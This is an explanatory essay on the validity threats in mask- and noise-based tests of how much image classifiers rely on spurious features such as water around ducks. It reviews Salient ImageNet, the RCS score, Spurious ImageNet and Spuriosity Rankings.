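# Validity threats in mask- and noise-based tests of spurious feature reliance

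## How the tests work and what they are taken to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers has used ImageNet, a collection of photographs gathered from web search engines and labeled by paid crowd workers. The version in common use has 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,300 training images per class and 50,000 other images for evaluation. A classifier's accuracy is the share of images on which its label matches the one in the dataset. In the yearly ImageNet competition, which allowed each model five guesses per image, the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how computer-vision researchers came to treat this error rate as a measure of progress in their field.

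Accuracy measures how often a classifier's labels are right, but it doesn't show which part of the image produced them. Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a classifier could score well on ducks by responding to water, then fail on a duck standing on a lawn. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) distinguish core features, which are visual features that are always part of the object a class names, from spurious features, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. For the class "drake" (a male duck), the bird's head is core and the water is spurious; for "band aid", fingers are spurious.

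Right answers can hide a good deal of reliance on such company. In *Corner Cases* (2025), the researchers painted the object out of ImageNet pictures and ran trained classifiers on what was left. For some classes, including snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and geyser, the classifiers still tended to give the name of the thing that was gone. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed small square patches from pictures one at a time and recorded how much confidence three classifiers lost. They looked separately at pictures that all three had labelled correctly. On the ping-pong balls among these, the most influential patch outside the box around the ball mattered on average 3.2 to 4.8 times as much as the most influential patch inside it. (A ping-pong ball can be smaller than one patch, so this is an extreme case.)

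### Making masks without drawing them

Measuring this kind of reliance across a whole dataset requires someone to mark which pixels show the duck and which show the water. Doing this by hand for a thousand classes is a lot of work. Singla and Feizi avoided most of it by using the internal units of a trained network as detectors and asking people only to say what each unit detects.

The researchers started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each picture that would most mislead the network, and the network learns to keep its answer despite the change. Earlier studies had found that single units in such adversarially robust models often respond to things a person can recognise, whereas units in ordinary models are harder to interpret. The robust ResNet-50 is the annotating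 model, which supplies the features and masks. The tested model, whose feature reliance the researchers want to score, is usually a different one.

The robust network's last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units, or neural features. Inspecting all of them for every class was impractical, so Singla and Feizi ranked them. For each class, they averaged each unit's activation over the training images that the robust network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the weight connecting the unit to the class score. The product is the unit's mean contribution to the prediction, and they kept the five units with the largest values. An earlier method selected the units most informative about a model's mistakes, so it overlooks spurious cues that help the model predict correctly, which are of most interest here.

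Crowd workers then labelled the five units. Each worker saw a description of the class, the five images that activated a unit most strongly, heatmaps of where the unit was active, and altered copies of the images that exaggerated whatever the unit responds to. The worker had to say whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object, or background. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature, and the majority decided; "separate object" and "background" both counted as spurious. In a first trial, the researchers defined a spurious feature as one that could be missing without changing the label, but workers marked the limbs of dogs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers replaced this with the definition based on parts of the main object. Under that definition, whether a feature counts as core does not depend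 on how informative it is.

In the 2021 version, this procedure covered 232 classes and 1,160 class-feature pairs, of which workers labelled 160 spurious. Ninety-three classes had at least one spurious feature, and for three of them (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt) all five features were spurious.

Singla and Feizi used each labelled unit to mark regions in images. For each class-unit pair, they took the 65 images of the class on which the unit was most active. A unit's single activation value is computed from a grid of its responses across the image. They rescaled that grid to run from 0 to 1 and stretched it to the size of the image. This neural activation map works as a soft mask, with values near 1 where the unit is strongly active and near 0 elsewhere. Workers checked a sample of the maps, but no one drew outlines. The final dataset has 52,521 images, each with one or more core or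 spurious masks.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, creating a larger dataset called Salient ImageNet-1M. It has 5,000 labelled pairs, 4,370 core and 630 spurious, and a test set of 226,946 images. At least one feature is spurious in 357 classes, and all five features are spurious in 15. Researchers still use these annotations. *LINE* (2026), for instance, uses classes from Salient ImageNet to check automatic descriptions of what a robust ResNet-50's units respond to.

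### Adding noise to a duck and to the water

With a mask in hand, the test itself is short. Take an image x and a mask m, draw a random number z for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi mostly used σ = 0.25, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.10 where it is 0.4, while pixels where the mask is 0 stay unchanged. They chose this level because a person can still see what the picture shows, so one would expect a sound classifier to keep its answer. The tested model labels the noisy images, and the score is the drop in accuracy.

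The class "drake" is their clearest example. An ordinary, non-robust ResNet-50 correctly labels 95.4% of the clean drake images, which it saw during training. Noise on either of the two spurious features lowers its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the three core features lowers it by at most 4.6. Each drop is measured on 65 images, so 41.5 points is a net loss of 27 correctly labeled images and 4.6 points is a net loss of three.

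The activation maps of different features differ in extent and brightness, so the same σ adds more noise to some images than to others. For the drake class, it added more noise through the spurious maps than through the core maps. Singla and Feizi therefore raised σ for the core features until the total noise was about the same as for the spurious features, or slightly higher. They measured total noise as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

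| Neural feature | Workers' label | Amount of noise at σ = 0.25 | Accuracy drop (points) | Amount of noise after raising σ | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | spurious | 47.5 | 41.5 | not raised | |
| 341 | spurious | 55.2 | 46.2 | not raised | |
| 1113 | core | 36.6 | 1.5 | 60.4 | 16.9 |
| 1339 | core | 32.9 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 16.9 |
| 736 | core | 28.9 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 7.7 |

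The core drops grow to between 7.7 and 16.9 points. The gap between the smallest spurious drop and the largest core drop shrinks from about 37 points to about 25, so about a third of the original gap came from unequal noise.

Singla and Feizi concluded that the model relies mostly on spurious features to recognise drakes. They also reported that in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is loose because a class can have as many as six pairs of one spurious and one core feature, and only one pair has to meet the threshold for the class to be counted.

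### Core accuracy and spurious accuracy

Accuracy drops for single features do not give an overall score for a model, so Singla and Feizi defined two averages. Core accuracy is the average accuracy when noise is added to spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is the average accuracy when noise is added to core regions. The names are easy to confuse because each refers to the region left free of noise. A model that recognises objects by their parts should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

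In the 2021 version, core accuracy used only the images that carried a spurious mask. Where an image had several, Singla and Feizi merged them by taking the highest value at each pixel. Spurious accuracy used the images that carried a core mask, merged in the same way. For both measures, they averaged accuracy within each class and then across classes. Four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, at every noise level. Singla and Feizi took this to mean that trained models do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

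A year later, Singla and colleagues gave three reasons to revise the definitions. First, the two accuracies could not be compared because they came from different pictures and largely different classes, since 985 classes in the enlarged dataset have a core feature and only 357 have a spurious one. Second, the spurious masks had done worse than the core masks when workers checked them. Third, the two kinds of mask can overlap, so noise meant for the background can also land on the object.

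In the revised version both accuracies use the same images, namely all those with at least one core mask. The researchers merge an image's core masks, widen the result somewhat (they had noticed that the masks often fell short of the whole core region), and call this c̃. Everything else in the picture counts as non-core. Core accuracy is now accuracy on

x + σ(z ⊙ (1 − c̃))

and spurious accuracy is accuracy on

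x + σ(z ⊙ c̃)

with σ = 0.25 throughout. The change is larger than it looks. The spurious masks have dropped out altogether. A feature that workers labelled spurious affects the score only by being absent from the core mask, and a patch of empty sky to which no unit ever responded now belongs to the same region as the water around the duck.

The revision also changed the results for models. Under the revised definitions, a standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 92.22%, a core accuracy of 84.47% and a spurious accuracy of 57.59%, so noise outside the core region lowers accuracy by about 8 points and noise inside it by about 35. In 2021 the same architecture had seemed equally sensitive to noise in either region. The classes and images changed along with the masks, so the new masks may not explain the whole change.

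One more correction followed. Some models tolerate noise of any kind in any place. Such a model keeps both accuracies high, and the gap between them stays small whatever cues it uses. Singla and colleagues therefore divided the gap by the largest gap that is possible at the model's average accuracy under noise, and called the ratio relative core sensitivity, or RCS:

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

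Here ā is the mean of the two accuracies. For the ResNet-50, the gap is 0.8447 − 0.5759 = 0.2688 and ā is 0.7103. The smaller of ā and 1 − ā is 0.2897, so the RCS is 0.2688 / (2 × 0.2897) = 0.464. An RCS of 1 would mean that the gap is as wide as it can be for that mean, and an RCS of 0 that noise in either region lowers accuracy equally. Singla and colleagues scored 42 models of that period and found that transformers scored well below convolutional networks on average.

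### Drawn masks and blanked-out regions

RCS adapts an older score that does not depend on activation maps. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used human-drawn masks instead. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures sorted into ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Each picture has a mask of the whole object and further masks for attributes such as wings, wheels or a beak. They added noise either to the object (the foreground) or to everything else (the background), at seven strengths from σ = 30/255 to σ = 210/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They tested each model on about 5,000 pictures with ten random draws at each strength, which gave some 350,000 trials per region.

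Their score, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), is the accuracy under background noise minus the accuracy under foreground noise, divided by 2 · min(ā, 1 − ā), where ā is again the mean of the two accuracies. RFS uses the same formula as RCS and differs only in the source of the masks.

RIVAL10, the dataset with drawn masks, has ten classes rather than ImageNet's thousand, so an ImageNet model cannot be tested on it directly. Moayeri and colleagues therefore froze each network and trained a new final layer on top. Singla and colleagues object that this changes how much weight each internal feature carries in the decision, and that some core features may no longer be useful when the task is as coarse as telling birds from trucks. Their own test leaves the model unchanged but assumes that the activation maps are reliable. The two scores also measure different things, since RIVAL10 separates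 the object from its surroundings but does not identify which things in the surroundings regularly accompany it.

Researchers also test a region by blanking it out instead of adding noise. Moayeri and colleagues also turned whole backgrounds grey, and others fill the region with black, a blurred copy of itself or an average colour. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which takes its images and masks from Salient ImageNet, divides each picture into a grid of 49 patches and replaces the removed ones with the mean colour of ImageNet. Blanking removes the cue completely, whereas noise at σ = 0.25 leaves it visible. Singla and Feizi still decided against blanking, because pictures with black holes in them are out-of-distribution, or unlike those that standard ImageNet models were trained on. If accuracy falls, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of the cue or the unfamiliar hole.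 They also thought that an inaccurate mask would matter less with noise, which leaves the content in place.

### Validity as a property of the conclusion

Both ways of editing an image yield a correct measurement, such as how many noisy images of drakes the model labelled correctly. Questions of validity concern what people infer from that measurement. In the standard textbook on experimental design, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) argue that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. They give the example of a randomised experiment, which can still lead to a false conclusion if more people drop out of one group than the other.

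A validity threat is a reason why a score may not measure what people take it to measure. The American Psychological Association distinguishes two kinds in its testing standards. A test may miss part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or it may also pick up something else (construct-irrelevant variance). Mask- and noise-based tests can have both problems. They don't measure a spurious cue that no mask marks. Singla and Feizi call their core accuracy incomplete for this reason, and add that their method may miss signals with no particular location in the picture. A model that handles grainy photographs badly will also lose accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with ducks or water.

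Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this way of thinking to machine learning. They argue that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. In their view, whoever draws the conclusion should state it exactly, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They borrow a comparison from the psychometrician Michael Kane, who likened the steps from score to conclusion to the spans of a bridge, where one broken span can be enough to close it. Few benchmark papers do all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from language processing and machine learning, found that only about half the papers discussed the validity of their benchmark and that nearly all had at least one weakness.

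### The argument in four premises

Singla and colleagues do state the central step of their argument. If a model does not use the content of a region, they write, then noise in that region should have no effect; so if noise there lowers accuracy, the model does use the region. The second half follows from the first by plain logic. The first half is a claim about how networks behave, and it could be false. Getting from there to "this model relies on spurious features more than that one" takes further assumptions, which come to four premises:

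1. The annotated features are ones the tested model could be using.
2. The mask covers the cue and little else.
3. The edit weakens the cue and does nothing else.
4. The errors that remain are equal across models, or the score corrects for them.

Premise 1 is needed because the features come from one robust ResNet-50 while the scores go to other models. It matters most when accuracy hardly falls, since the tested model may either ignore spurious cues or use one that the ResNet-50 never responded to. In the revised version, the premise has to hold for core features too. If a tested model recognises drakes by their curled tail feathers but none of the annotated units responds to tails, the tail lies outside the core mask, and the test counts the model's reliance on it as reliance on a spurious feature.

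If the activation map for water extends over the duck, the noise damages both, and damage to either could explain the 41.5 points. Premise 2 assumes this does not happen. Singla and colleagues themselves show a spurious mask that centres on the background but covers much of the object. *Seeing Through Distractions* uses a spurious mask only if a separate object detector finds the cue in roughly the same place, and discards masks that cover more than a quarter of the picture.

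The drake example departed from premise 3 because unequal amounts of noise inflated the contrast between water and bird. Singla and Feizi could measure that inequality and remove it, but other side effects are harder to equalise. Noise adds a grainy texture to the picture, grey and black fills add flat shapes with sharp edges, and a network may respond to the texture, shapes or edges themselves.

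Premise 4 is needed only for comparisons, such as a ranking of 42 models, and not for the claim that one ResNet-50 recognises drakes by their water. RCS corrects for one difference between models, their average tolerance of noise. If masks made by a ResNet happen to suit other ResNets better than they suit transformers, RCS does not correct the resulting error. For plain accuracy, there is good evidence that rankings are more stable than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs, models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. This evidence does not carry over to RCS, because the new photographs were the same change for every model, whereas a mask or a type of noise may disadvantage one architecture more than another.

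## What it means for a model to rely on a cue

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion they support is vague. A noise test can show that a classifier labels fewer ducks correctly when noise is added to the water. Someone who reads that the classifier "relies on water" may expect it to miss a duck on a lawn, or to label an empty pond as a duck. A classifier can make either of these errors without making the other.

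### Four claims that "reliance" can express

Take a classifier, the class "duck" and the cue water. The sentence "the classifier relies on water" can express any of four claims:

- Corrupting the water in a picture of a duck changes the classifier's output (sensitivity).
- Without the water, the classifier no longer labels the picture "duck" (necessity).
- Water alone, with no duck in the picture, makes the classifier answer "duck" (sufficiency).
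- Among natural photographs of ducks, the classifier is less accurate on those with little water (dependence across a population).

Necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by repeatedly changing only that feature and counting how often the output changes. It measures sufficiency by holding the feature fixed, varying everything else, and counting how often the output stays the same.

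Under mild noise like that in the tests, none of the four claims implies another, as four hypothetical classifiers show. Each gives a picture a number of points and labels it "duck" if it gets 50 or more.

| Invented classifier | Sensitive to noise on water? | Water necessary? | Water sufficient? | Less accurate where water is scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 points for a bird, plus up to 20 for water | yes | no | no | no |
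| B: 30 points for a bird (60 in close-up), plus 30 for any water | no | yes | no | no |
| C: 100 points for a bird or for water, whichever it finds | no | no | yes | no |
| D: 80 points for a bird (40 if half hidden), nothing for water | no | no | no | yes |

Noise on the water lowers A's total, but the bird alone is enough for the label, while water alone is not. B still detects water under mild noise, so its total stays at 60. Removing the water completely lowers B's total to 30 for a duck at ordinary distance. But if photographers happen to photograph ducks on land in close-up, B labels those correctly too, and its accuracy on natural photographs shows no gap between land and water. D ignores water and does worse on land only because ducks there tend to stand in long grass.

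(Complete removal is an exception to this independence. If a cue is necessary, then taking it away entirely has to change the output.)

The noise tests record labels, not points, which makes it hard to distinguish a model's sensitivity to a cue from its need for that cue. Classifier A would lose no accuracy on clearly visible birds, only on pictures where the bird is faint (worth 40 points, say) and the water was making up the difference. A drop in accuracy therefore depends on the strength of the other evidence in the pictures as well as the weight the model gives the cue.

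### When either of two cues is enough

A noise test is most likely to miss classifier C, because C can still label the image correctly from the bird when the water is corrupted, or from the water when the bird is. Core accuracy and spurious accuracy therefore both stay high. If both are 95%, the gap between them is zero, and so is RCS. A classifier that uses only the bird but tolerates noise very well could get the same accuracies and the same RCS, even though it would not label an empty pond a duck, as C would.

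Singla and colleagues mainly argue that if accuracy drops when a region is corrupted, the model uses that region. Redundancy doesn't undermine this inference, but it does invalidate the reverse one, that the model doesn't use a region if accuracy doesn't drop. Readers make the reverse inference when they take high core accuracy as evidence that a model doesn't use the background.

A model may also be able to predict the class from either of two spurious cues, such as water or reeds. A test that corrupts one feature at a time, as in the drake example, then makes both look harmless. The revised core accuracy avoids this by adding noise to everything outside the core region at once, but it still can't detect that water is substituting for the bird.

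Theories of causation have long dealt with this problem. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) uses the example of arsonists who drop matches in a forest. If two people drop matches and one match is enough to start the fire, removing either match changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the fire. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adopts a definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that handles such cases more sensibly. Under this definition, a cause is any member of a smallest set of conditions that would change the outcome if they changed together. For C, the set is the bird and the water. Testers who use this definition have to corrupt cues in combination, and ten cues have 1,023 combinations.

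Real networks probably fall between full redundancy and none. *MiMu* (2025) describes transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, trained on pictures where the background, a watermark or both indicated the class. The researchers tested the models on pictures with random backgrounds and watermarks. The model trained with only the background cue did worst. Models trained with both cues scored between the two single-cue models, which the researchers take to mean that the models trained with both cues relied less on the background. How much a network uses one cue depends on which other cues were in its training data.

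### One cue, measured three ways

Real classifiers can also rely on a cue much more in some of the four senses than in others. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a model that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. Most COCO pictures of rackets also show people. When the researchers covered the people with grey boxes, the model's prediction about the racket changed in 63% of pictures. On untouched photographs, the model detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when no one was, a gap of 45.4 points. But on photographs without a racket, a person's presence raised the false alarm rate by only 0.5 points.

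So people were necessary in a large share of the pictures and sufficient in almost none. A test for false alarms alone would have found almost no reliance on people. Covering people also changed more answers than expected from the model's answers on pictures that had no people to begin with, perhaps because the grey boxes had an effect of their own or because rackets photographed without people are easier to see.

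Sufficiency also depends on what surrounds the cue: a cue that is sufficient against a blank background can become insufficient when a little more of the scene is restored. Kelly and Chockler looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's label when they mask everything else. For one photograph of a ladybug, a small patch was enough for a ResNet-50 to output the label "ladybug". Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The model labeled the whole photograph "ladybug".

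The top label may also lead by a very small margin. In a picture of a washbasin, the model gave the smallest sufficient patch the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full picture. A confidence of 0.04 can be the highest because the confidences for a thousand classes sum to 1.

### The matchstick and the bird feeder

Using context isn't always a fault. Singla and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 correctly labelled an image of a burning match "matchstick", even though most of the stick was outside the frame. The units for the flame, a spurious feature, were far more active than usual and those for the stick far less, so the flame seems to have made up for the missing stick.

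The flame was probably necessary in this picture, although the researchers inspected the network's activations rather than removing the flame to check. It may not be necessary in pictures where the stick is plainly visible. A picture of a candle would better test whether the flame is sufficient.

For the class "hummingbird", the evidence suggests the opposite. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found photographs of bird feeders without birds that four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". The feeder is sufficient, at least in those photographs. It can hardly be necessary in general, since it is clearly visible in only about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. If a picture shows both a hummingbird and a feeder, adding noise to the feeder might well leave the prediction unchanged.

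The classifiers answered "hummingbird" even for photographs that showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. For the photographs without bees, "hummingbird" is arguably the closest of the 1,000 labels they must choose from, which do not include "bird feeder".

What separates these two cases is how the context combines with the other evidence. If the stick and the flame provide independent evidence, a classifier that weighed them correctly would follow Bayes' rule:

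odds of "matchstick" = prior odds × weight of the stick evidence × weight of the flame evidence

Each weight is how many times more likely a sight is in pictures of matches than in other pictures. When the stick is out of frame, its weight is close to 1, so the flame rightly determines the label. In the feeder picture, the absence of a bird is also evidence. Suppose feeders are 100 times more likely in hummingbird pictures than in other pictures, but a clear view with no bird is 1,000 times less likely. The product of these weights is 0.1, so the odds of "hummingbird" should fall to a tenth of what they were.

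Neuhaus and colleagues report that hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only in pictures of the class "hummingbird", so the classifiers had no opportunity to learn that a feeder isn't proof of a hummingbird. Treating it as proof caused no mistakes on those pictures, but it did on pictures from elsewhere. ImageNet's own test pictures contain no empty feeders, so they would never have exposed the problem.

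Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class on its own. They distinguish two ways this can happen. A classifier may assign the class to pictures that belong to no class, such as pictures of empty feeders. Or two classes may share a cue that is more common in one of them. For example, jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

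That criterion is too narrow as a general account of harm. People in the tennis pictures almost never triggered the label on their own, yet the model missed more than half of the rackets photographed without people. A better criterion would be whether using a cue causes errors, either missed objects or false detections, on the pictures the model will be applied to.

People also recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), but their answers suffer much less than networks' do when the surroundings are missing. The networks in the paper failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one described an empty green landscape as "a herd of grazing sheep".

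How the cue relates to the correct label also matters, regardless of how the model uses it. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) counts a feature as non-spurious if adding it to a picture would change the correct label. A dog's face passes this test, but grass does not. The rule would be too strict if it also excluded every feature that is insufficient alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses the word "not" in reviews, which by itself is weak evidence of a review's verdict, though removing it can reverse the verdict. A model that ignored all such features would misread these reviews.

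Singla and colleagues tried to count how often spurious features help or hurt classification. For each class, they compared images that the robust ResNet-50 had wrongly assigned to the class with images it had correctly assigned. In 84 of 324 classes, the misclassified images activated the class's spurious units more and its core units less, which suggests that the spurious cue caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, with spurious units more active in the correctly classified images. The other classes fit neither pattern. These comparisons only cover activations in a single network, so they don't prove what caused any particular error, but they make it hard to claim that spurious features always hurt.

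### Spurious ImageNet: the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues turned their definition of harm into a test of sufficiency. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains only unedited photographs that show a cue without its object, so the test uses no masks, noise or blank patches.

The researchers began with an adversarially robust ResNet-50 and used a form of principal component analysis on its last layer to find 322 spurious features in 233 classes. They selected 100 of these, one per class. For each, they searched the roughly nine million photographs in OpenImages and sorted the results by how strongly each one activated the feature. A photograph qualified if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers labeled it as the absent object. They kept 75 photographs per feature, or 7,500 in all.

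The score compares photographs of the cue alone with ImageNet's validation pictures of the real object. For the hummingbird class, the AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the tested model assigns a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a randomly drawn photograph of a real hummingbird than to a randomly drawn photograph of the cue alone. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The researchers averaged the AUC over the 100 classes.

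| Model | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then on the 1,000 classes | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | | |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Some classes had very low AUCs, which the averages don't show. For "Band Aid", the robust ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.246. This means that when a photograph with a Band Aid was compared with one without, the model gave the one without a higher "Band Aid" probability about three times in four.

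ImageNet-21k has some 21,000 classes, including several of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. Training on it first helped both architectures. The models in the middle column are again limited to 1,000 labels but keep most of the improvement, so the lack of a correct label can't fully explain the errors. Transformers had worse RCS scores than convolutional networks, but they did not do worse on this test.

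A cue can often be sufficient for a label even when the AUC is high, because AUC only measures how the model ranks pictures against each other. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L trained first on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93. It still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill", though it was more confident when there was a quill. For "puck", every photograph without a puck got the label. In ordinary ImageNet pictures of that class, the puck is tiny or out of view, and the researchers conclude that the model never learned what a puck looks like.

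The test's main weakness is that its pictures were selected partly by how classifiers labelled them. A photograph of a feeder could be included only if at least two of four classifiers mistook it for a hummingbird. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a model would mistake an arbitrary feeder for a hummingbird, and they may be biased against those four classifiers. The robust ResNet-50, which was one of the four and also supplied the features, has the lowest score. Selection is unlikely to account for most of that, however, because another robust ResNet-50, from Salient ImageNet, scored 0.651 and was not used in the selection.

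Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small check without an automatic filter. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of buildings and canals without a gondola, and of US flags without a flagpole. The robust ResNet-50 labeled 6, 8 and 7 of them, respectively, as the missing object. Thirty photographs of three known weak spots can't establish a general rate, but they show that the errors also occur without the filter.

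### Spuriosity Rankings: natural pictures with more or less of the cue

To measure dependence across a population, one needs pictures of the same object with and without the cue. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found them in ImageNet's own validation set. They reused the spurious labels from Salient ImageNet and scored each picture by how strongly it activated the spurious units of its class:

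spuriosity of x = average over the class's spurious units of (activation on x − class mean) / class standard deviation

A picture of an otter in rippling water scores high, and one of an otter on land scores low. From the 50 validation pictures in each class, the researchers took the ten with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the high-scoring pictures minus its accuracy on the low-scoring ones.

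Wang and colleagues computed the gap for 89 models on every class with a spurious feature. For every model, accuracy averaged over classes was 10% to 30% lower on the low group. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models. Models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. They conclude that which spurious cues a model picks up depends far more on the training data than on the architecture or the training method.

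The figures fit that conclusion, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. Each class's gap is measured on 20 pictures, and all 89 models are tested on the same 20. One badly lit or mislabelled picture can lower the accuracy of nearly every model. This widens the differences between classes and raises the correlation between models, whatever cues the models use.

The gap was negative in 15.7% of classes. Models were 54.2% less accurate on car wheels when the spurious cue, the body of a car, was prominent, presumably because they answered with a type of car. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the pictures in the top tenth by spuriosity contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. Some of the apparent errors therefore occur because a picture of more than one object has only one label. Negative gaps also cancel positive ones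 when a model's gaps are averaged over classes, so a small average need not mean that the model makes little use of spurious cues.

The method's weakness is that a single robust ResNet-50 both supplies the features and ranks the pictures. If a tested model uses a cue that this network does not detect, pictures with and without that cue are scattered across both groups, and the gap does not reflect the model's reliance on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that most models pick up the same main patterns. Natural pictures with and without a cue can also differ in other ways, like the half-hidden ducks of classifier D. The cue for "lighter" is a flame in the dark, and Wang and colleagues note that lighters are much easier to see in the pictures without it. This better visibility may offset the loss of the cue and make the gap too small.

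Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, dropped the robust network and combined both kinds of natural-image test. They asked language models that accept images questions such as whether a photograph shows a fire hydrant. GPT-4 proposed cues for each object, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed the cue. This gave four groups: object and cue, object only, cue only, and neither. Comparing the two groups that contain the object measures dependence across a population. Comparing the other two groups shows how far the cue alone leads the model to answer that the object is present.

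GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO photographs with the cue and 67.6% in those without it. On photographs without the object, it reported the object 26 times as often when the cue was present. These figures are for the worst cue for each object. Hosseini and colleagues generated 32 candidate cues per object, filtered them, and kept the one with the largest gap. Picking the largest of many noisy gaps somewhat exaggerates its size, though a comparison with random rankings indicated that chance alone did not produce the gaps. Because the chosen cue can differ between models, Hosseini and colleagues say that their results cannot directly compare models.

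## Whether one robust model's features stand for those of other models

Singla and colleagues scored 42 classifiers with masks from a single adversarially robust ResNet-50. Their argument depends on this network responding to the same cues as the classifiers being scored. If it responds to different cues, the score will be weak evidence of what a tested model uses, even if the masks are accurate and the noise is harmless.

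### Why researchers annotate a robust model

In a robust network, altering a picture to raise a unit's activation exaggerates something a person can see, which helped the crowd workers label the units. Singla and Feizi give an example in which a heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture shows that the unit responds to the wires. In ordinary networks, the same procedure often produces changes too faint to notice. Neuhaus and colleagues chose a robust network for the same reason.

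That suggests people can interpret the network's features, but it isn't evidence that other networks share them. The annotating model is also a much weaker classifier than most of the models it helps to score. In a comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, it labels 57.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50, so something in those images helps the standard network more than the robust one.

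The premise that cues transfer from the annotating model to a tested model combines three claims:

- The cue accompanies the object in the tested model's training data (presence).
- The tested model responds to the cue when it assigns the class (use).
- The tested model uses the cue to a similar degree as the annotating model does (degree).

The claim about degree is needed, even though the noise test is meant to measure degree, because the researchers kept only the five units per class that contribute most in the robust network. A cue that ranks ninth in that network therefore gets no mask, even if it ranks first in the tested model.

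### What the crowd workers confirmed

Singla and colleagues checked their annotations for all 5,000 pairs of class and unit. For each pair, they took the 260 training pictures of the class that activated the unit most, about a fifth of the class. They showed five workers the heatmaps for 15 of these pictures, including the five that activated it least, and asked whether the heatmaps all highlighted the same attribute. The workers confirmed this for 4,216 of the 4,370 core features (96.48%) and 547 of the 630 spurious ones (86.83%). In the 2021 version, which used only the top 65 pictures, workers had confirmed 152 of 160 spurious features.

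(The published accounts differ on the threshold. Singla and colleagues write that a majority of the five workers had to agree, whereas Wang and colleagues, describing the same study, write that at least four had to.)

These rates support the claim about presence. If a unit highlights water in both the first and the 260th picture of a drake, then water appears with drakes in many ImageNet images. The rates don't show whether the tested models use such features. The workers never saw those models' output, so the percentages would have been the same whichever models were tested.

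Spurious features failed the check nearly four times as often as core features, which was one reason for dropping spurious masks from the revised scores. The 154 core features that failed still matter because the published definition of the test set includes every labelled pair, whether or not it passed.

### Five units per class

Five units per class may be too few to cover even the features that the annotating model uses. In the 2021 version, Singla and Feizi counted the spurious features at each rank, from the unit that contributed most to the class down to the fifth. They found at least 19 at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at the higher ranks. They concluded that a thorough analysis might have to go beyond five units.

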